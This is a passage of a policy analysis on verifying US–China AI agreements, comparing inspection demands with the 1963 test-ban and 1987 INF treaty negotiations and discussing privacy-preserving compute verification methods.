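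| Chance that an innocent rival refuses | Chance of guilt after a refusal | Chance of guilt after acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 67% | 1% |

A state's refusal to be inspected is strong evidence of cheating if inspections are safe enough that innocent states nearly always accept them, but it is barely evidence at all if inspections are dangerous for everyone. A government that wants to learn something from its rival's answer therefore has a selfish reason to protect the rival's secrets. Safe inspections also make a rule that treats refusal as a breach work much better, because the rule will rarely punish an innocent state.

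The government that asks for inspections can also show good faith by accepting them first. In the INF talks, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections but later refused to accept them on its own soil, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing. A government could avoid this embarrassment by putting its own laboratories and military bases through a trial inspection before it makes a demand.

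Opening one or two sites to the rival before asking for anything in return would be a stronger signal, since a government that only wanted to spy would be less willing to do so. Equal access can still require unequal sacrifices. If American laboratories have the better methods, they have more to lose from a visit, while a more closed country such as China has more to lose when foreigners talk to its officials and see its bases. An American offer to go first would be credible because of what the United States stood to lose, but that potential loss would also make the offer hard to get through Congress.

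Inspectors from a neutral organization might help, because they could report only whether the host was complying. But both sides would have to trust them to keep everything else secret and to report any violation they found. The CIA infiltrated the inspections in Iraq even though the inspectors worked for the UN.

### Separating compliance from secrets

Arms controllers have long tried to limit what inspectors see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on "managed access", a host facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, put away papers, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking for banned substances. It may also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in some other way. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years,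 so it is unclear how well these rules would work against a determined cheat.

Negotiators of the INF Treaty found a technical solution to part of the problem. American inspectors needed to check for banned missiles leaving a Soviet factory that also made permitted ones. The United States devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Daley proposes a similar requirement for AI, which he calls "filterability", meaning that inspectors can separate evidence of compliance from the host's other secrets. The host must be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they should not have seen. Daley wants engineers to test how much leaks out when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites an experiment that measured and reduced leakage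 in six small verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that such methods could protect a whole system from a hostile state. The methods also could not limit what spies learn elsewhere.

Software can carry out some inspections without exposing more of the host's information than the inspector needs. The basic method in *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) is to run an agreed program on the host's private data and send the inspector only the result, with proof that the right program used the right data. Both sides can read the program beforehand to confirm that it keeps nothing else, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have run a demonstration in which organizations jointly examined code and then ran it on data they kept secret from one another.

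That demonstration relied on technology such as confidential computing, which keeps the data on a chip secret even from the machine's owner. The latest Nvidia chips support it. Harack considers it good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China, because it was designed for business customers. Reading the program also gives little protection if someone has tampered with the chip that runs it.

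For more sensitive work, Harack suggests combining cryptographic commitments with a neutral data center that both sides would build and guard. The host's chips would produce the commitments as they run. These are short codes that fix what the data was without revealing it. The host would later bring selected data to the center, where computers would confirm that it matched the codes, check it against the rules and release only the verdict. The inspectors' tests could also stay secret, which matters because a host that knew them could train a model to pass them, and because a test for knowledge of biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information. The center would need extraordinary protection because it would hold secrets from both countries.

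Cankaya's design, which taps the cables between servers, is meant to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust. Each side would use its own computers and exchange data only as light through optical fiber. Before any fingerprint left the building, the host could recalculate it to check that the inspectors' device was sending nothing else.

An inspection system could leak secrets by encoding a hidden message in its verdicts. If it sends 10,000 verdicts a day, each either "compliant" or "violation", it can leak at most 10,000 bits a day, or about 200 words of text. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than two million years, but leaking a useful training method might take only a few days. Sending that much would require about half the verdicts to be "violation", though, which would be obvious. With only ten violations among the 10,000 verdicts, their pattern could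 encode about 14 characters. Restricting the output to verdicts therefore protects weights very well and methods fairly well, provided that the host controls every other way for information to leave the building.

### What engineers have built so far

Most of this equipment is still experimental. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two pilot projects from 2026. In one, Amodo is building a system that reruns samples of computing work on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, the company Lucid Computing operates racks of H100s where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification equipment and publishes its results, including failures. These are sensible first tests, but a large data center has thousands of racks, and a state could spend far more on an attack than a small test team.

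Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about computing inside data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. In making this estimate, they assumed that militaries use AI for secret work and that developers can spread training across small sites. They expected verification of AI inside weapons to remain limited even after those five years because the details are so sensitive.

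None of the pilots addresses undeclared sites. A cable tap or a trusted chip protects secrets only after the host has declared the data center and allowed the equipment to be installed. If inspectors suspect that a building is an undeclared data center, they have to visit it in person, and it may contain secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

Managed access could still help at military sites if inspectors were looking for something large. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, so a host could let inspectors measure a military building's power supply and cooling while its rooms stayed locked. If the building used much less than 10 megawatts, the inspectors could leave without seeing anything secret. If it used more, the host would have to explain what the power was for, and a legitimate military computing center could not easily do so without revealing some of its work.

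Lower limits require much closer searches, because a meter at the gate would not reveal a hundred H100s. Inspectors might have to open every server cabinet on a military base to rule out a cluster of 17 H100s, which MIRI's draft treaty would forbid outside monitored facilities.

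## How strict demands affect the chance of agreement

A worst-case standard produces many demands, and a rival has to accept all of them. Each demand narrows the bargaining range, the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls this a tension between "verifiability" and "negotiability".

Suppose an AI agreement without inspections would be worth 10 more to a rival than no agreement, and the other government asks for five measures. The costs in the table are invented.

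| Demand | Cost to the rival | What the rival still gains |
|---|---|---|
| A register of all AI chips | 2 | 8 |
| Foreign inspectors in declared data centers | 2 | 6 |
| Advance approval of training code | 2 | 4 |
| Interviews with researchers | 2 | 2 |
| Visits to any building at short notice | 3 | −1 |

Each of the five demands has a sensible purpose, and none costs even a third of what the agreement is worth. Together they cost more than the agreement is worth, so the rival refuses. It would accept any four of them, but a government that follows the worst-case standard can't agree to that, because a cheater would use the route left unguarded. Gan's example is similar, since neither country would pay for more than about 49% detection.

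However, compensation can raise the 10, as American food probably did at Kumchang-ri, and so can fear of what will happen without an agreement.

### The nuclear test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to verify because their tremors could resemble those of earthquakes, and the Soviet Union had many earthquakes. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and designed a network of 170 to 180 stations on land and 10 on ships. They agreed that inspectors would still have to visit the sites of some tremors. New American tests then showed that the experts' methods for telling explosions from earthquakes worked less well than they had thought.

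A cheater might also muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley notes that the effect was real, but that its usefulness depended on the geology, on how well the cheater could build the cavity and contain the explosion, and on what other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters stressed how difficult decoupling would be and what would happen to a state caught trying it.

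The argument came to center on how many Soviet sites inspectors could visit each year. The figures below come from a chronology in *Time* and from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963).

| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| From November 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |

Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the United States wanted one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such tremors a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, and 100 tremors would mean 20 inspections. In November 1962, Dean, who led the American delegation, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that better instruments would allow a cut to between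 eight and ten inspections. The deputy minister answered, "then there can be no agreement."

Soviet officials believed Dean had offered about three inspections, which he flatly denied. Kennedy had hoped the Soviets would match the American reduction. Khrushchev replied that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three visits only to get an agreement. Each leader therefore thought he had already made the important concession.

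As a rough calculation, suppose there were 60 unidentified tremors in a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 5% chance of reaching the site of the test, and seven would have a 12% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chances of reaching at least one would be 23% and 47%. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven visits would be far from certain to find a test. Dean objected that a quota of three might in practice amount to only one, because inspectors would never want to use their last visit and have none in reserve.

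Besides the number of visits, the governments disagreed about the size of the area to search, the nationality of the inspectors and which tremors would justify a visit. Dean could not tell whether the Soviet offer gave inspectors a right to enter or only meant that they might be invited. A compromise on five visits might still have failed over any of these issues.

According to the IAEA, the Western powers proposed two draft treaties in 1962. One banned all nuclear tests and required inspections, and the other exempted underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both. In May 1963, 34 US senators urged another attempt at the partial ban, and in July Khrushchev endorsed one. The negotiators finished the treaty within ten days, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

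The treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could already detect with its own instruments. It reduced radioactive fallout but, as the Nuclear Museum notes, did little to limit the arms race. Underground testing stayed legal because opponents of a full ban had refused to risk a few small secret tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand tests underground.

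### Sincere doubt and obstruction

The American and Soviet governments probably meant much of what they said, and the 1985 SIPRI study finds little reason to doubt that each believed in its position. The Americans considered a promise to disarm meaningless without adequate controls, while the Soviets saw inspection without disarmament as close to espionage.

In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows the test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. She finds that the assumptions behind US verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant limits. Daley concludes from Gallagher's history that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but that politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept and sometimes exploit real uncertainty to get the outcome they want.

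Different administrations could reach opposite conclusions about the same treaty. Reagan's predecessors had called the verification provisions of existing nuclear test treaties adequate, but the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that his administration found them insufficient.

*The politics of verification* (1993), a journal article that shares its main title with Gallagher's book, goes further and accuses opponents of a ban in American debates on limiting nuclear tests of misrepresenting the uncertainties in US monitoring, then presenting them as a fatal flaw in seismic verification. It argues that adequate verification was feasible and that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several administrations to face the underlying question. The article is openly sympathetic to a ban, so its judgment of the opponents' motives needs some caution.

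Negotiators' conduct can be better evidence of their motives than their speeches. A negotiator with sincere doubts can usually say what evidence would be enough, and will ask for less when the instruments improve. The American negotiators of 1963 look fairly sincere by this test, because they lowered their demand as seismology advanced. A negotiator who wants to block an agreement has no such reason to lower a demand, and may be embarrassed if the other side accepts it.

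A government contains both sincere doubters and committed opponents of an agreement, and they can support the same strict demand for different reasons. A president who needs the doubters' votes may have to adopt a standard that the opponents helped to write.

### The missile talks of 1987

The other side sometimes accepts a strict demand, as happened in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Reagan's opening position in 1981 was the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union destroyed those it already had. A diplomat writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared this to offering a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012) write in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* that some officials seem to have supported the proposal because they expected Moscow to refuse.

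The Soviet Union refused the zero option for years. It accepted in 1987, after the United States had deployed missiles in Europe and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power wanting better relations with the West. An extreme demand can therefore succeed if the other side's situation changes enough.

As part of its plan to verify missile cuts, the United States proposed in March 1987 that each side could inspect any suspect facility at short notice, with no right of refusal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*, few American officials believed the Soviets would accept the whole package. One said the Soviets could in principle ask to see CIA headquarters, but the Americans would then ask to see KGB headquarters. He expected both sides to show restraint.

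The Soviets accepted the principle, to the Americans' surprise. The National Security Archive (2019), which published records of the talks, says that in April Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a more comprehensive system than the United States was ready for. By December the two sides had switched their traditional roles. In separate discussions about long-range weapons, a Soviet marshal offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber, and Paul Nitze replied that the United States could not agree to that.

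Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies opposed the original American proposal for missile inspections because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official said that the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall." In August, the administration reduced its demand to challenge inspections at only a few facilities.

It explained that the Soviets had since agreed to eliminate all these missiles worldwide, so there would be no active factories or launch sites left to inspect. This was partly convincing. Under a total ban, a single missile proves a violation, whereas under a limit of 100 missiles, inspectors have to count them all. But a total ban does not make missiles hidden in secret warehouses easier to find, and those warehouses were the reason for "anywhere, anytime" inspections.

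A writer in the Foreign Service Journal recalls that many in the Reagan administration did not want any agreement that could be reached and argued for deliberately unrealistic terms, including these inspections. Others probably believed in the original demand until they imagined it applied to their own country. Nobody seems to have studied carefully what accepting it would mean for American facilities.

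The final treaty allowed inspections only at listed sites. An American inspection official told the National Academies that there were 133. Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year at first and 10 a year later, and could keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say* reported that many experts put the chance of catching a cheater below 50% in the early years. The head of the US arms control agency thought it might reach 90% by the end of the 13 years of inspections, largely because a cheater would eventually have to test its missiles.

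Conservatives correctly complained that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty could not guarantee Soviet compliance, but by June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

### Verification in 31 agreements

Two cases can't show whether danger usually leads governments to accept stricter checks. A larger comparison, which Uppsala University published in 2026, tries to answer that question. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 arms control agreements a verification score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

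- the number of verification mechanisms
- how much access inspectors get
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or reject them
- what the agreement says about national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones. This suggests that a weapon's danger matters, but there were large exceptions.

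| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty (surveillance flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

The Biological Weapons Convention scores little higher than the Antarctic Treaty, although biological weapons are among the most dangerous in existence. The Open Skies Treaty scores above the average for high-risk agreements. Wan and colleagues think the politics of each negotiation explains these outliers better than the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union could each demand strict terms from the other and had similar reasons to, whereas agreements among many states tend to have weaker verification.

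The scores are less exact than their decimals make them look. The researchers chose the weights themselves, giving 2.0 each to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, 1.5 each to automatic inspections and coverage, and less to the other two features. Readers can change the weights in an online tool and see how the ranking changes. The work came out of a two-day research event. The scores are based on the text of the treaties, so they don't measure how often inspectors would catch cheating.

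The database also includes only agreements that governments reached, so a demand that ended a negotiation doesn't lower any score. For example, the inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union argued over in the 1963 talks appear in no treaty. High scores in the database show that governments sometimes accept intrusive checks, but they can't show how many other agreements were lost because someone asked for such checks.

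For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by specified events to be easier to obtain than deep access to systems and training data. That seems a reasonable guess, although it rests on an analogy with weapons that are mostly easier than AI to distinguish from civilian goods.

### Daley's feedback loop

In the test-ban talks, the two sides' numbers moved toward each other. Daley fears that in AI talks they could move apart. A host worries about what a rival could infer from its data, so it shares less. The rival then doubts compliance more and asks for more access. The politicians and agencies whose approval the rival needs cite the same doubt and insist on a higher standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which gives the host more reason to worry.

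AI can help inspectors find a forbidden training run, but it also lets them learn more from harmless records, so better monitoring can make the host government less willing to cooperate. Both governments may be reasoning from the worst case, the inspecting government about hidden training runs and the host about stolen secrets.

The size of each reaction determines whether this loop of demands and withholding levels off. Suppose a government demands 10 units of access. The rival responds by withholding 5 units of other information, and the government then demands those 5 as well. If the rival keeps withholding half of each new demand, the total demand levels off at 20. If the rival instead withholds as much as each new demand, the total grows without limit.

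Daley's argument is plausible, but the two older cases don't show a runaway loop. The American and Soviet positions were 17 inspections apart in 1960 but only four or five apart in 1963. In 1987, Soviet openness led Washington to ask for less. The problem could be worse for AI because better algorithms keep changing what inspectors must look for, while the physics of earthquakes stayed the same.

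Daley wants joint tests of evasion before governments commit to a standard, to slow the cycle of new technical objections. The parties would agree in advance on what a cheater could do, disclose who paid for the tests, have independent teams repeat them and publish the range of uncertainty. An opponent could still call the remaining risk unacceptable, but would find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time agreement came close. The precedent is a group of scientists whose methods later went into the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but they spent two decades developing those methods, and AI negotiators would have to work much faster.

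Another approach is to change the technology so that inspectors need to see less. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. This would help with rules on weapons but would do little about a secret training run, since the cheater would not follow the cartel's standards.

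### Leaders who believe the danger

MIRI argues that agreement is possible even with strict demands. It concedes that the political will for its draft treaty does not exist today, but says that world leaders who shared even a fraction of its fear of extinction would accept fairly invasive inspections, spend billions of dollars improving them, and turn to harsher methods if the first ones did not give enough confidence. On this view, governments should first ask whether the measures would work, because the will to adopt them could follow.

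This is a serious objection to the table at the start of this section, where the rival valued an agreement at 10 and avoiding the five demands at 11. If the rival's leaders came to believe that a race would probably kill everyone, they might value the agreement at 1,000, and the same demands would hardly affect their decision. Governments have accepted extraordinary sacrifices when they thought their survival was at stake. MIRI gives the example of how the Second World War transformed American life.

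MIRI also expects frightened leaders to enforce the rules aggressively. They would tell other states to accept monitoring or risk the destruction of their AI infrastructure, even if those states would see such an attack as a reason to retaliate. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint", although it expects sanctions and diplomacy to come first. A credible threat would make refusal more dangerous and so widen the bargaining range. The threat might work against a small country, but a state with a large nuclear arsenal would be much less likely to believe it, and trying to carry it out could start the war that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

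The argument depends on which danger leaders believe in. In the earlier deterrence model, leaders who think a race would end in catastrophe have little reason to cheat, but leaders who expect the winner to control the world, and expect to win, have a strong reason. Daley points out that a state expecting to win such a race would have no incentive to join a system that warned its rival. Raising the alarm about AI could therefore make agreement easier or harder, depending on which belief spreads.

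The test-ban talks offer a partial test of MIRI's claim. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close to nuclear war. In December, Khrushchev wrote that the end of the crisis made it possible to settle the question of tests, and he revived the offer of inspections his government had withdrawn a year earlier. Fear may well have helped raise his offer from no inspections to three, but it did not lead him to accept seven or Kennedy to accept three. MIRI could fairly reply that neither man thought a few secret underground tests would end the world.

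### Friedman's critique and the two governments

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the writer Dave Friedman criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan, which needs less access than MIRI's draft. He argues that even if both sides shared the same fear, the hardest questions would remain open: who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits, who inspects sites linked to the military, and who gains most after a slowdown.

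The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these concessions would attract Beijing but could make the deal unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that preserved a large American lead could be unacceptable in Beijing, which would see it as containment. Better monitoring can't solve either problem because it doesn't change how the benefits are divided.

He also doubts that understanding the danger would change Chinese leaders' minds. They might understand it fully and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international system that exposed secret research and limited the Party's power. An American president would face different obstacles. Private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' objections, and the Senate would have to consent to a formal treaty.

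Friedman reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that in their analysis they estimate about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

The American and Chinese governments' statements so far fit Friedman's account better than MIRI's hopes. President Xi has called for monitoring, the two governments have agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi has proposed discussing worldwide rules, but none of these steps commits either government to limit training runs or admit foreign inspectors. The United States has even revoked its order requiring American companies to report their largest runs.

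These statements are consistent with MIRI's claim, which is only about what leaders would do if they believed the danger. But that claim is hard to test, because if a government refuses strict inspections, MIRI can always answer that the government's leaders are not yet frightened enough. Friedman's claim about what Chinese leaders might prefer is equally hard to test, because he infers it from their general goals. His practical advice depends less on guesses about motives. He would begin with narrow duties and reversible concessions, such as notifying the other side of large projects, allowing limited access to declared civilian data centers, and setting up crisis hotlines.

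### What each kind of agreement lets a state detect

A strict proposal that nobody signs detects nothing. Its supporters have to compare it with the monitoring they could actually obtain.

| Case | The strict demand | What a state could detect without it | What the weaker agreement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | Seven visits a year to suspicious tremors | Tests in the air, under water and in space, and larger ones underground | No new monitoring, but a ban on the tests that states could already detect |
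| Missiles, 1987 | Inspections anywhere, at any time | Flight tests and visible bases | Counts at listed sites, inspectors at a factory gate and short-notice visits |
| AI (hypothetical) | A search for every small cluster | Large data centers, plus whatever spies learn | Records of declared chips and checks on declared data centers |

The 1963 treaty is the less encouraging precedent because it left out the activity that was hard to verify. An AI agreement that copied it might leave all but the largest data centers unrestricted. The 1987 treaty banned all the missiles, including hidden ones, and its parties accepted that inspectors might miss some.

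A government can compare a strict proposal with a moderate one, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that strict verification would reveal 95% of large secret programs, moderate verification 50%, and spying without any agreement 20%. If the strict proposal has a 10% chance of acceptance, the overall chance of discovering such a program is 27.5%. If the moderate proposal has a 60% chance of acceptance, it is 38%. The strict proposal does better only if its chance of acceptance is above 24%.

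A government could also ask for strict terms first and fall back later, as the United States did in 1987. If the failed attempt does no harm, this raises the overall chance of agreement to about 44%. But if it damages relations and halves the moderate proposal's chance of acceptance, the overall chance falls to about 36%, slightly lower than if the government had started with the moderate proposal. Opening with an ambitious demand is therefore reasonable for a government that is willing to retreat from it, but a government that applies the worst-case standard cannot retreat.

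A weak agreement can lead to a stronger one. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the more important long-range ones, and the IAEA gained wider powers after it missed Iraq's secret nuclear program.

A limited agreement doesn't always lead to a fuller one. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty committed its parties to keep seeking a ban on all nuclear tests, but it probably also reduced public pressure for one, because much of the protest had been about fallout. According to the U.S. Department of State, when other countries convened a conference in January 1991 to extend the treaty to underground tests, the United States made clear that it would block the change. In 1996, states concluded a separate treaty banning all nuclear tests, but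 it has not entered into force.

Baker recommends that governments plan for expansion from the start. They would build a limited system for AI, with legal powers and inspection methods they could extend quickly if they became willing to. If MIRI is right that fear will eventually change leaders' minds, governments would already have trained inspectors and working equipment.
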